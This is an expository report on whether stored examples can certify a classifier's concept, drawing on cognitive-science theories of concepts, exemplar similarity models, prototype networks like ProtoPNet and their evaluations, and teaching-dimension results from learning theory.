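# Whether Stored Exemplars Can Certify What a Classifier's Concept Means

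## Concepts, exemplars and what a certificate would have to show

A classifier sorts inputs by labelling them, for example as spam or not spam. Engineers train most modern classifiers by adjusting them on many labelled cases until their labels mostly match the given ones. Nobody writes down the rule by which the trained classifier sorts, so people who want to know it often look at examples, either ones the classifier stores or inputs to which it responds strongly. Psychologists, philosophers and learning theorists had all studied what a set of examples can show before anyone asked the same about neural networks.

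Suppose a messaging service runs a filter that labels some incoming messages "threat." The service stores twelve examples with that label, and an auditor reads them to decide whether the filter catches all threats and only threats. One is "I know where you park and I'll be there tonight with a hammer." The other eleven are much like it, each addressing the reader and mentioning a weapon or an injury. Any competent reader would call all twelve threats, and the auditor is convinced that the filter works.

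Strictly, the auditor now knows only that twelve messages are threats in the auditor's own judgement. If the auditor also runs them through the filter and each comes back with the label, that adds twelve facts about the filter. But the same facts would be true of a filter that flags every hostile message, or of one that flags any message pairing "you" with a weapon or an injury. They would even be true of a filter that flags everything, since the examples include no harmless message. The label "threat" doesn't help to tell these filters apart, because the engineers chose the word, while training determined what the filter does. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) makes the same point about learners in general: two agents can share a symbol without attaching it to the same concept.

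### Concept, extension and intension

*Concepts and Categories*, by Medin and Rips, gives the common view among psychologists that a concept is a mental representation that picks out a set of things. We can apply this notion to a machine without assuming anything about minds. The filter's concept is whatever it sorts by when it gives the label "threat", and the intended concept is the one its makers wanted it to sort by.

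The extension of a concept is the set of all items that fall under it. For the filter, that means every message it would label a threat, including messages nobody has written yet. The auditor has seen twelve messages, but 26 letters and a space can form 27<sup>200</sup> strings of 200 characters, a number with 287 digits. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, yet the filter would give or withhold its label on each.

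A concept's intension is the condition or description that determines which items fall under it. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) gives one exact definition of an intension as a set of properties on only the dimensions that matter to the concept. The intension the service had in mind might be "expresses an intention to harm the reader", but a trained network's intension may be a long calculation that no short sentence captures.

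An intension fixes an extension, but an extension does not fix an intension. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, illustrate this with "gold" and "element with atomic number 79", which refer to the same stuff in different ways. So the auditor faces two gaps, one between twelve examples and the whole extension, and another between the extension and the condition that determines it.

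Laurence and Margolis also distinguish two senses in which a concept applies to an item. The item may be in the concept's extension, or somebody may judge that it is. A person who takes a whale for a fish judges that a concept applies to something outside its extension. The filter cannot misapply its own concept in this way, because its labels determine which messages fall under that concept. Every mistake the filter makes is therefore a mismatch between its concept and the intended one, and an auditor studying the filter's examples can find a mismatch only by comparing them with the intended concept.

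### Exemplars a system consults and exemplars people collect

The auditor's twelve messages could have come about in two ways. Suppose first that the filter is a nearest-neighbour classifier, a system that stores labelled cases and classifies each new one by its similarity to them. This filter flags any incoming message that is similar enough to one of the twelve. The twelve are constitutive exemplars, meaning that the system consults them when it classifies. If one is deleted, the filter may stop flagging some messages.

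Prototype networks, which mostly classify images, take a related approach. Such a network learns a set of reference points in training, scores a new image by how closely parts of it match them, and shows each reference point to the user as an image patch. The patch illustrates the list of numbers that the network calculates with, so a user who studies it sees something close to the mechanism but not the mechanism itself.

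Suppose instead that the filter is an ordinary neural network, and that an engineer searched last month's messages for the twelve with the highest "threat" scores. These are evidential exemplars, collected afterwards to show what the system responds to. The network never consults them, so losing the file would not change any label. Researchers also collect the inputs that most strongly activate a single network feature, meaning a neuron or a direction in the network's internal activity that they treat as a unit of meaning. These inputs are called the feature's top-activating examples. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis, describes another kind, in which a researcher explains one decision by showing the user similar items, usually from the training data, that received the same prediction.

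Sometimes a researcher starts with the examples. To find out whether a network represents stripes, a researcher can collect pictures of striped things and look for a direction in the network's activity that separates them from other pictures. The pictures express the researcher's concept, but the direction may not apply to exactly the same things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of work on the insides of neural networks, acknowledges that what a network has learned may differ from human concepts, and cites changes to an image that people cannot see but that make the network misclassify it. The network's activity may not even determine which concepts to extract from it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes an ambiguity in automatic extraction methods, where the same change to a concept can translate into different changes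 inside the network.

The auditor sees the same printed page of twelve messages in either case, but the messages play a different role in each filter. In the nearest-neighbour filter, they are part of the mechanism. If the auditor also had the similarity function (the rule that gives a number for how alike two messages are) and the threshold above which a message counts, they could work out the label of any message by hand. The neural network doesn't compute labels from the twelve messages. They are a sample of the filter's behaviour, so it makes sense to ask which messages the engineer searched and why these ranked highest. For instance, the auditor can't tell from a list of the highest scores how low a message can score and still get the label.

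### Three strengths of certificate

In this report, a certificate is evidence that guarantees, under stated assumptions, a stated claim about a concept's extension. What it must show depends largely on the claim.

The most modest claim a certificate could make is that the filter's concept matches the intended one on nearly all inputs of a given kind, such as English messages like those the service carried last month. People hold each other to roughly this standard. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a child as having learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never met before, and allows that she may have learned it more or less well. But a single figure for overall agreement can mislead. If 200 messages in 100,000 are threats, a filter that never flags anything agrees with the intended concept on 99.8 percent of them.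 A useful certificate would therefore give separate figures for threats and harmless messages.

Even if the filter does well on both figures, it could still be flagging any message that pairs "you" with a weapon or an injury, if most of last month's threats did that and few other messages did. The stronger claim, that the two concepts match on every possible input, would then be false, because the filter would miss "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down" and flag a nurse's "your injury is healing and you can go home tomorrow". *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* has a similar case with pictures of airplanes and cartoon characters. Blue images often show airplanes, so colour alone partly separates the two groups until blue cartoons appear.

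The strongest of the three claims is that the filter sorts by the intended property, meaning that it labels a message a threat exactly when the message is one, and because it is one. This claim can be false even if every label is correct. Suppose a second program first checks every message against the service's written definition of a threat, without error, and adds a 1 or a 0 to the end that nobody can forge. A filter that reads only this digit agrees with the intended concept on every input it can receive, but it sorts by the digit and would stop working if someone switched the second program off. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, make the same distinction using bachelors. If no bachelor happened to wear a wedding band, going without one would be as true of bachelors as being unmarried, but it would still not be part of what makes a man a bachelor.

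"Every possible input" arguably should include messages with false digits, in which case this filter fails the second claim too. Even then, the second and third claims differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* entry gives the example of equilateral and equiangular triangles: the two properties have the same extension and different meanings. A device that measures sides and one that measures angles will agree on every triangle, but they will disagree on a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, because its angles are equal and its sides are not. An auditor who cares only about labels, and who has established the second claim for everything the system will ever receive, gains nothing from the third. The third claim is useful when the range of inputs may widen, or when the reason for a label matters in itself, as it would to someone whose account the service closed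 over a "threat".

### Four accounts of what a concept consists of

All of these claims compare the filter's concept with a human one, so they depend on what a human concept is. Psychologists have given four main answers, which they intended as accounts of the mind. Each also describes a way to build a classifier and gives the twelve examples a different status.

On the classical view, people store a concept as a definition, a set of properties that every member has and that together suffice for membership. A square is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles, and people classify a new figure by checking for those properties. The usual objection comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who could find no property that defines games. Solitaire, for example, has no teams, and ring-around-a-rosy has no winner. Smith and Medin regard this as good evidence against the classical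 view but not a disproof, since failing to find defining properties does not show that there are none. If "threat" did have a definition, the auditor's twelve examples could rule out some properties, because any property that one of them lacks cannot be necessary. But a property they all share may still be incidental, like the missing wedding band.

Prototype theory grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s. In *Principles of Categorization*, she argued that people can think of a category through its clearest cases without settling its boundary, much as two neighbours know whose land they are standing on without knowing exactly where the line runs. She did not claim that the mind stores a best example, and she called the single prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction". In the version later psychologists developed, which Gregory Murphy's chapter *Theories* (2002) describes, people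 store a summary of the whole category as a list of weighted properties. They judge a new case by adding the weights of the properties it has, subtracting the weights of those it lacks, and comparing the total with a threshold. For threats, the properties might be naming a harm (4), speaking of the future (3), addressing the reader (2) and containing an insult (1), with a threshold of 1. "See you outside your gym tomorrow, coward" names no harm but scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2, so it counts as a threat. "You are a coward" scores −4, so it does not. With these weights no single property is necessary, so the auditor could get a rough idea from the twelve messages of which properties weigh most, but not a definition.

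In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify using only remembered cases, without a summary of the category. A new item calls up the stored items that resemble it, and it probably goes to the category whose members it resembles most. Robert Nosofsky later extended this exemplar theory to properties that vary by degrees. People may also know general facts about a category, but on this theory they don't use them to classify. The nearest-neighbour filter is a simple machine of this type. Even here, reading the exemplars may not amount to reading the concept, because, as Medin and Schaffer note, a stored exemplar need not be a full record. Someone who expects colour to determine the category may remember little about shape. Similarly, a filter might store only which words occur in each of the twelve messages, while the auditor reads whole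 sentences.

Murphy and Medin put forward the theory-theory in 1985, arguing that neither of its rivals explains why some properties count and others do not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of birds, which have eyes, feet and skin as well as wings and beaks, yet only the wings and beaks seem to make them birds. On this view, what people store includes knowledge of how a category's properties are related and what causes them, and they decide a new case partly by reasoning. Murphy describes a child who sees a small, grey, fuzzy animal paddling after a large white goose and concludes that it is also a goose, because babies are smaller than their parents and stay close to them. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes*, explains that such knowledge differs from a plain list of properties because it includes the relations between them, so an item with the right properties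 in the wrong relations is a poor match. "I will hurt you" and "you will hurt me" mention the same two people and the same injury, but only the first is a threat. Readers also use background knowledge of this kind to recognise the message about the shop, which contains no hostile word. Murphy concedes that the theory is incomplete, since knowing why an airplane has wings will not tell anyone where the propellers go. Likewise, someone who fully understood why people threaten each other would still need examples to learn which emoji a particular gang uses to do it.

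## Similarity: what turns stored exemplars into a classifier

A system that classifies by exemplars also needs a similarity function and a decision rule that turns similarities into a label. Without them, the twelve threats stored in the nearest-neighbour filter do not determine which messages it flags. For example, "I know when you finish work" has the same cold tone as the message about the hammer but mentions no weapon. Whether the filter flags it depends on how much weight the similarity function gives to tone and to weapons, and on how the decision rule uses the resulting similarities.

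### The generalized context model

Nosofsky's version of exemplar theory, the generalized context model, specifies both parts. It represents each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size or brightness, and predicts in three steps how a person will classify a new item.

The first step measures how far the new item *x* lies from a stored exemplar *y*:

*d* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*|

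The formula takes the gap between the two items on each dimension *i*, multiplies it by that dimension's weight, and adds up the results. The weights represent attention and sum to 1, so a person who attends more to one dimension attends less to the others.

The second step turns distance into similarity:

*s* = exp(−*c* · *d*)

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between items grows. The number *c* sets how fast it falls. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in many data sets that people's readiness to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls with distance in roughly this way.

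The third step compares the categories. The probability that the person puts the item in category A is its summed similarity to A's exemplars, divided by its summed similarity to all the exemplars:

*P*(A) = Σ<sub>A</sub> *s* / Σ<sub>all</sub> *s*

Suppose a small filter rates every message from 1 to 4 on two dimensions, the warmth of its tone and how explicitly it mentions harm. It stores one threat at (1, 4), which is cold and explicit, and one harmless message at (4, 1), which is warm and mentions no harm. A new message, "I know when you finish work", gets the rating (1, 1). It is as cold as the threat but, like the harmless message, doesn't explicitly mention harm. Let *c* be 1.

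If tone has a weight of 0.8 and harm a weight of 0.2, the new message lies 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from the threat and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 from the harmless message. The similarities are exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.549 and exp(−2.4) ≈ 0.091, and the probability of the label "threat" is 0.549 / (0.549 + 0.091), or about 86%. With the same exemplars, swapping the two weights lowers the probability to 14%.

| Weight on tone | Weight on harm | Distance to the threat | Distance to the harmless message | Probability of "threat" |
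|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 14% |

An auditor could not discover the weights by running the two stored messages through the filter. The messages are 3 apart on both dimensions, so the distance between them is 3 under any weights that sum to 1. All three filters in the table therefore give each stored message its own label with a probability of 95%.

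The auditor would learn even less from reading only the stored threats, because the harmless exemplars also affect the result. Suppose the filter stores a second harmless message, "Running late", at (2, 1). With a weight of 0.8 on tone, it is only 0.8 from the new message, and the probability of "threat" drops from 86% to about 50%, even though the stored threats haven't changed.

The probability also depends on *c*. With the weights in the table's first row, raising *c* to 3 increases the probability to above 99%, and lowering *c* to 0.1 reduces it to about 54%.

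A person's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so the model predicts a probability. A filter has to give a label, so its engineers must also choose a rule for turning the probability into a label. If they pick the more probable category, the filter flags the new message in the first row of the table but not in the third. If they care most about missed threats and set the threshold at 10%, it flags the message in every row. They might instead copy the label of the single nearest exemplar, without summing similarities. If a message is at a distance of 1 from one threat and 1.5 from each of three harmless messages, the nearest exemplar is a threat, but summing the similarities gives "threat" a probability of only 35%.

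### Kernels

Kernel methods in machine learning use almost the same construction. A kernel is a function that takes two items and returns a number, often a measure of their similarity, and exp(−*c* · *d*) is a standard choice. A kernel classifier scores a new item by adding up its similarities to stored training cases, each multiplied by a weight learned in training. Kernel logistic regression converts this score into a probability and is a close relative of the generalized context model. Stored cases and a good similarity function can make a strong classifier. For example, the support vector machine, another kernel method, once overtook the best hand-tuned neural network at reading handwritten digits, with much less engineering effort.

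An auditor would also have to know the weight on each stored case. With equal attention to tone and harm, the small filter gave the new message a 50% chance of being a threat. If the filter weighted its stored threat three times as heavily as its stored harmless message, that chance would be 75%.

Kernel methods also show that a classifier's accuracy on its stored cases proves little. If *c* is very large, each case is similar to almost nothing but itself. The classifier can then reproduce any labels on its stored cases, even labels assigned by coin toss, while its scores for other items fall to nearly zero. Engineers guard against this with regularization, a penalty in training that discourages complicated solutions. The size of the penalty affects where the boundary runs, so two teams that use the same cases and kernel but different penalties can end up with different concepts.

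### Is similarity too flexible to explain anything?

We could have given the new message any probability of being a threat from 5% to 95% by changing only the weights. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) sets out an old objection based on this freedom, then answers it. Any two things share as many properties as we care to list, and differ in as many. The message about the hammer and a birthday greeting both contain vowels, and both were written after the fall of the Roman Empire. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and held that a claim of similarity means nothing until the speaker adds in what respect. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener may not know what she means until she explains that both are keen chess players, and then the word "similar" adds nothing. Murphy and Medin used this point to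 support the theory-theory, arguing that if something else has to select the properties that count, similarity is as much a result as a cause.

Experiments support the claim that similarity is flexible. Medin and colleagues describe one in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets. In another, an experimenter showed young children an object and asked them to find a second one. The children relied more on shape if the experimenter had called the first object a "wug" than if it had no name. Physics novices sort problems by surface features, whereas experts sort the same problems by the principles used to solve them.

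Nosofsky accepts all this, and his model lets the weights change with the task. He adds that, with practice, people tend to shift their attention to the dimensions that best separate the categories in front of them, so a psychologist can often predict the weights from the training cases before seeing anyone's answers. In one experiment, people learned to sort figures that varied along two dimensions, one more useful than the other. The boundary they drew between the categories was shifted towards the one they would have drawn using only the more useful dimension. Rival theorists took this as a sign that people were partly following a verbal rule, but Nosofsky showed that extra attention to the more useful dimension would produce the same shift.

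This reply works only where the exemplars favour some weights over others. In the small filter they do not, since tone and harm separate the two stored messages equally well. More exemplars might settle the weights. For example, a few warm messages containing explicit threats would favour weighting harm more heavily. Without such exemplars, the weights depend on something else, such as the values the engineers started training with.

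Medin and colleagues defend similarity differently, arguing that comparing two things itself helps to fix which respects count, and does so in regular ways that psychologists can study. A five-year-old who hears that a cloud is like a sponge tends to explain that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later. The basis of the comparison changes with age, but the change takes the same direction in many studies of children.

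Some features of human similarity judgements still do not fit a simple distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed that these judgements can be asymmetric. His subjects found North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Even so, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts Nosofsky's finding that distances match human judgements very well if the weights can vary with context. The paper applies this idea to neural networks, using a task in which people pick the odd one out given a context image. It finds that a network's similarities come closer to people's if they also depend on the context.

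Goodman objected to people calling things "similar" without saying how. For an auditor, this objection is much weaker once someone writes down the similarity function, because a formula with its weights filled in specifies exactly how similarity is computed. The practical difficulty is obtaining that formula and understanding the dimensions it uses.

### When prototypes do fix an extension

If the auditor has all of this, a few stored points can determine the label of every possible item. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on this fact in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He represents a domain such as colour as a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness, and places one prototype in it for each category, such as the clearest red and the clearest orange. Every shade belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest. This rule divides the whole space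 into cells, forming a Voronoi tessellation.

The rule also applies to shades nobody has seen. So a finite list of prototypes fixes an infinite extension, given the distance measure and a way to locate any item in the space.

If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the cells are also convex, meaning that anything between two members of a category is a member too. Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts in general are convex, which would help explain how children learn them from so few cases. Convexity also makes examples stronger evidence, because if the auditor knows that a category is convex and that two items belong to it, every item on the line between them must belong as well. The inference doesn't cover items off that line, and it depends on the distance measure. Nosofsky's formula, which adds up the gaps on separate dimensions, can produce cells that are not convex.

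The auditor would need the prototypes of all the categories, not just the one of interest. If the engineers add a prototype for jokes, some of the space that was classified as threats becomes classified as jokes, even though the threat prototype has not moved. And since every point has a nearest prototype, even gibberish gets a label unless the engineers also limit how far a member may be from its prototype.

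The auditor also cannot replace a category's exemplars with their average and expect the same boundary. Suppose a filter scores messages on a single scale of hostility, and stores harmless messages at 0, 1 and 5 and a threat at 10. A new message scores 7. Its nearest exemplar is the harmless message at 5, so a nearest-neighbour filter classifies it as harmless, and the generalized context model with *c* = 1 gives "harmless" a probability of 74%. But the harmless messages average 2, and the new message is closer to the threat than to that average. A filter that compares it with each category's average therefore classifies it as a threat, and the model's formula, applied to the averages, gives "harmless" a probability of only 12%. Averaging moves the nearest-neighbour boundary from 7.5 to 6.

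Sometimes averaging destroys the distinction between categories altogether. Suppose messages are scored on tone and harm, with threats at (1, 1) and (4, 4) and harmless messages at (1, 4) and (4, 1). Both categories average to (2.5, 2.5). A filter that stores all four messages can separate the categories, but one that stores only the averages has the same point for both.

It is hard to tell from a filter's labels which kind of filter it is. In many experiments, people classify the average of a category as accurately as the cases they studied, even though they have never seen the average. Psychologists once took this as evidence that people store an average, but exemplar models predict the same result because the average resembles many stored cases at once. The filters in the hostility example also agree on most messages. Their labels differ only between 6 and 7.5, so an auditor who tested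 only typical messages would not notice the difference.

### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, to distinguish 200 bird species. They wanted the network to reason the way an ornithologist might explain an identification, by pointing to a wing bar or a head and saying which species it resembles.

An ordinary image network first divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and calculates a list of numbers for each cell, with 128 or more numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the distance from each prototype to all 49 cells, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the highest score for each prototype, so a head prototype can match a head anywhere in the picture. For each species, it then multiplies every prototype's score by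 a weight and adds up the results. It picks the species with the highest total.

Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all. In their example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The score is log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where *d* is distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The two scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

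Training pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all the cells away from prototypes of other species. Afterwards, each prototype moves to the position of the nearest cell from a training photograph of its own species, so the patch that users see for each prototype comes from a real photograph. According to Chen and colleagues, the network is about as accurate as the same network without prototypes.

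So the auditor of a ProtoPNet has the reference points, the distance formula and the decision rule, which seem to be all that Gärdenfors's theory requires, but the dimensions of the space are unfamiliar. Psychologists who use the generalized context model often derive the dimensions from people's judgements of similarity, so items that are close together in the space look alike. ProtoPNet's 128 dimensions come from training the network to name birds correctly, and nobody knows what each one measures.

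A displayed match therefore does not show whether the network responded to shape, colour or texture, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks. In their example, a network sorted neighbourhoods by house price using patches so large that each contained several things, any of which the network might have responded to. Some later designs illustrate each prototype with several patches, but users still have to guess what the patches have in common.

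### The network's similarity and the viewer's

A viewer who interprets the patches by eye assumes that patches that look similar to a person are also similar by the network's measure, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions of this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using three ProtoPNets they had trained on the bird photographs.

Some test photographs were first altered so slightly that people could not see the change. The networks still named the right species, but the best match for a prototype showing a bird's head was now a bird's stomach. A high similarity score from the network therefore did not guarantee a likeness that people could see.

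For the other half, Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks after compressing the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the image. Test photographs of those species matched the prototypes well if they were compressed too. The uncompressed versions looked almost the same to people, but their similarity scores were much lower. The networks had learned to use the traces of compression, and the displayed patches did not reveal this. This result matters more in practice because it can happen without tampering. For example, a hospital could train such a network by accident if it scanned sick patients on one machine and healthy patients on another.

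Both experiments compared the network's scores with what the researchers could see. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) instead recruited 950 people to judge the explanations of four image classifiers, with 50 people in each study. Two were prototype networks: ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and explanations for four possible species, with the names removed, and had to pick the right species. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. So the patches carried some information, but far from enough to identify the species reliably.

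In another task, the participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. An auditor who finds a set of patches convincing should therefore not put much trust in that impression.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were, and compared the ratings with the networks' scores. The correlation was only 0.06 for ProtoTree, and they found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either.

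*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for hiding the networks' similarity scores and for grouping the prototypes by species, which is not how many of these networks classify. It adds that people give unreliable answers when rating a vague quality on a fine scale. Hiding the scores may well have made it harder to pick the right species, but it is less of a problem for the comparison of ratings, since participants who had seen the scores could have copied them. Unreliable ratings, however, tend to lower any correlation, so the figure of 0.06 may understate how far people and the network agree.

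*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) made a larger comparison, using 22 automatic measures instead of human judges. It covered four sets of images and three designs: ProtoPNet; ProtoPool, in which species can share prototypes; and PIP-Net, which also shares prototypes but learns them differently. In all three, a prototype often seemed to stand for one thing in a single photograph but matched several different body parts across the whole test set. A prototype that a user sees as a patch of wing may therefore also respond to heads.

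The same study shows that users see only a small part of the calculation. For an average bird photograph, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the best match. Most of these had no effect on the score for any given species, because the network's weights link each species to only about 14 prototypes on average. But an explanation usually displays just a few of the best matches. Removing the prototypes that seemed to represent background lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, which suggests that the network had been making some use of them.

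Schlinge and colleagues report accuracies of 67% to 74% on the birds, several points below the original papers' figures. They attribute the gap mostly to their training set-up, which they kept uniform to make the comparison fair. Better-trained networks might have cleaner prototypes, so the findings apply most directly to networks trained under similar conditions.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the patches make sense. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) demonstrated this with ProtoViT, a newer prototype network. Three versions of it identified the 200 bird species with accuracies of 84.5%, 86.1% and 87.2% when their prototypes came from photographs of birds, and 77.8%, 83.6% and 85.7% when they came from photographs of cars. In one case, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity of its eye to a car's headlight, which scored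 3.23 out of 4.

The headlight is a constitutive exemplar because the network compares the bird's eye with the numbers it calculated from the headlight. Yet nobody could learn from a headlight what a least auklet looks like. A prototype affects the classification through its position in the network's space, and patches from very different pictures can lie close to the same position. Baniecki and Biecek's result does not show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless, because they chose the cars deliberately, whereas a normal ProtoViT takes its prototypes from the right species. They also point out that the weights applied to the similarity scores affect accuracy, and that researchers still need to separate this effect from that of the prototypes. But an auditor can no longer take a network's accuracy as proof that its patches show what matters.

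### Bringing the two similarities together

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that these are faults of particular networks, which better training can reduce. Hoffmann and colleagues did not reject the approach, and found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet's matches more stable but lowered its accuracy. PIP-Net's training uses a similar idea, teaching the network to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. When Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness, colour and compression of test images, PIP-Net's matches moved the least of the three designs. PIP-Net was also the most accurate on all four sets of images, so greater stability need not reduce accuracy.

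Stable matches can still make no sense to a person, so some researchers have asked users to correct them. Elhadri and colleagues describe one method in which people remove prototypes that respond to irrelevant things, and another that adjusts the prototypes to people's recorded preferences. They note that both methods have trouble when a prototype mixes several concepts, because it is then unclear which concept a user is approving or rejecting.

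In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let people split mixed prototypes. They showed 54 participants prototypes from PIP-Nets trained on birds, cars or pets, with several patches for each prototype. If a participant thought a prototype mixed two things, such as heads and wings, they sorted its patches into two groups, and the system trained a separate prototype for each group. The task took each person six to ten minutes. Participants then judged 88% of the split prototypes for birds, 84% for cars and 80% for pets to be more consistent than before. In a separate test, where a program chose the groups, accuracy on birds stayed at 84.3%.

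These results are encouraging for a method that needs few resources, but the researchers tested only the ten most inconsistent prototypes for each set of images, where improvement was easiest. On a set of artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. When participants sorted the patches, they agreed with one another 89% of the time for birds and 87% for cars, but only 50% for pets. Michalski and colleagues suspect that the pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Whatever the cause, aligning a network with "the viewer" assumes that viewers share a similarity function, and these viewers did not seem to share one for the pets.

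A more recent design is meant to choose better prototypes from the start. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes look more like the input than those of competing networks, according to two automatic measures that roughly track human perception. The paper acknowledges that human judges would have been better but says using them was not feasible. In a further test, the network learned to sort images into 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower classes whose labels it never received. It was still much better than its competitors at picking prototypes from the input's own narrow class. This is good evidence that its similarity function follows distinctions that people also make, at least for everyday objects.

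None of these studies measured how well people can predict the network's similarity scores on new images. Researchers could test this by showing people a prototype and several unfamiliar patches, then asking which patch the network would score as most similar to the prototype. The test would need to include some compressed images and some pictures of cars.

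## Identification: when labelled examples leave only one concept

An auditor who cannot work out a system's similarity function may still be able to identify its concept from labels alone, if it is one of a limited number of candidates. The candidates are all the concepts the auditor considers possible before seeing any examples, and learning theorists call this set the concept class. Each labelled example rules out the concepts that would label that item differently, and the remaining concepts form the version space. Once only one concept remains, the auditor knows the label of every item, including untested ones.

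A set of labelled examples that leaves only one concept in the class is a teaching set for that concept. The size of the smallest such set is the concept's teaching dimension. Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme*, define the teaching dimension of a class as the largest teaching dimension among its concepts. Several groups introduced the idea independently, and the usual reference is a 1995 paper by Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns.

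### Three classes on the numbers from 1 to 100

Suppose a device accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The auditor can enter any number and see the result.

In the easiest case, the auditor knows that the device accepts exactly the numbers from some *k* up. The class then has 100 concepts, one for each *k*. If the device accepts 60 and rejects 40, *k* must lie between 41 and 60, so 20 concepts remain. If *k* is 53, the labels "53 yes" and "52 no" leave only one. The labels for *k* and *k* − 1 are enough to identify any *k* above 1, and the single label "1 yes" identifies *k* = 1.

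Finding the right two examples takes longer. An auditor who starts without knowing *k* can halve the version space with each test, but may need seven tests, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 concepts. The teaching dimension measures how many labels it takes to confirm a concept that somebody already suspects. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) point out in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* that it is, in general, a lower bound on the number of tests.

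Suppose the device accepts the interval from 30 to 60, but the auditor knows only that it accepts some interval. To identify which one, the auditor needs four labels: 29 no, 30 yes, 60 yes and 61 no. Without "30 yes", for example, the interval could start at 31. Fewer labels are enough if the interval reaches an end of the range or contains a single number.

If the device could accept any set of numbers, the class has 2<sup>100</sup> concepts, and the label of one number gives no information about the others. After 99 labels, two concepts remain that differ on the last number, so the auditor needs all 100 labels. The four labels that were enough to identify an interval would leave 2<sup>96</sup> candidates here, even though the device is the same.

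Even a small class of concepts can be hard to teach. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, give the example of a class made up of the empty set and every set with exactly one item. If the device accepts only 53, the label "53 yes" identifies its concept. But if it accepts nothing, the auditor has to test all 100 numbers, because the device might accept any number left untested. An auditor who suspects that a filter makes an exception for one secret phrase has the same problem.

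Moran and colleagues also show that a simple class can have no finite teaching sets. If the device accepts all fractions from some threshold up, no finite list of labels identifies the threshold, because another fraction always lies between the highest rejected example and the threshold. But the auditor can make this gap as small as they like, so they can still learn nearly every label.

### Learning from positive examples

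The auditor in the opening example saw twelve threats and no harmless messages. Suppose the number device has a threshold of 53, and the auditor sees all 48 numbers it accepts. Every threshold *k* from 1 to 53 fits these examples, so positive examples alone cannot rule out a lower *k*. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) defines a positive teaching dimension, which counts only positive examples and is infinite if no set of them identifies the concept. In this class it is infinite for every *k* above 1.

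A learner can still arrive at the right answer without being able to prove it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner who receives the members of an unknown set one at a time, in any order, and makes a guess after each. The learner succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right set. For the threshold device, the learner can guess each time that *k* is the smallest number seen so far. Once 53 appears, this guess is right and never changes. But the learner cannot know that, because the examples so far don't rule out 52 as the next number.

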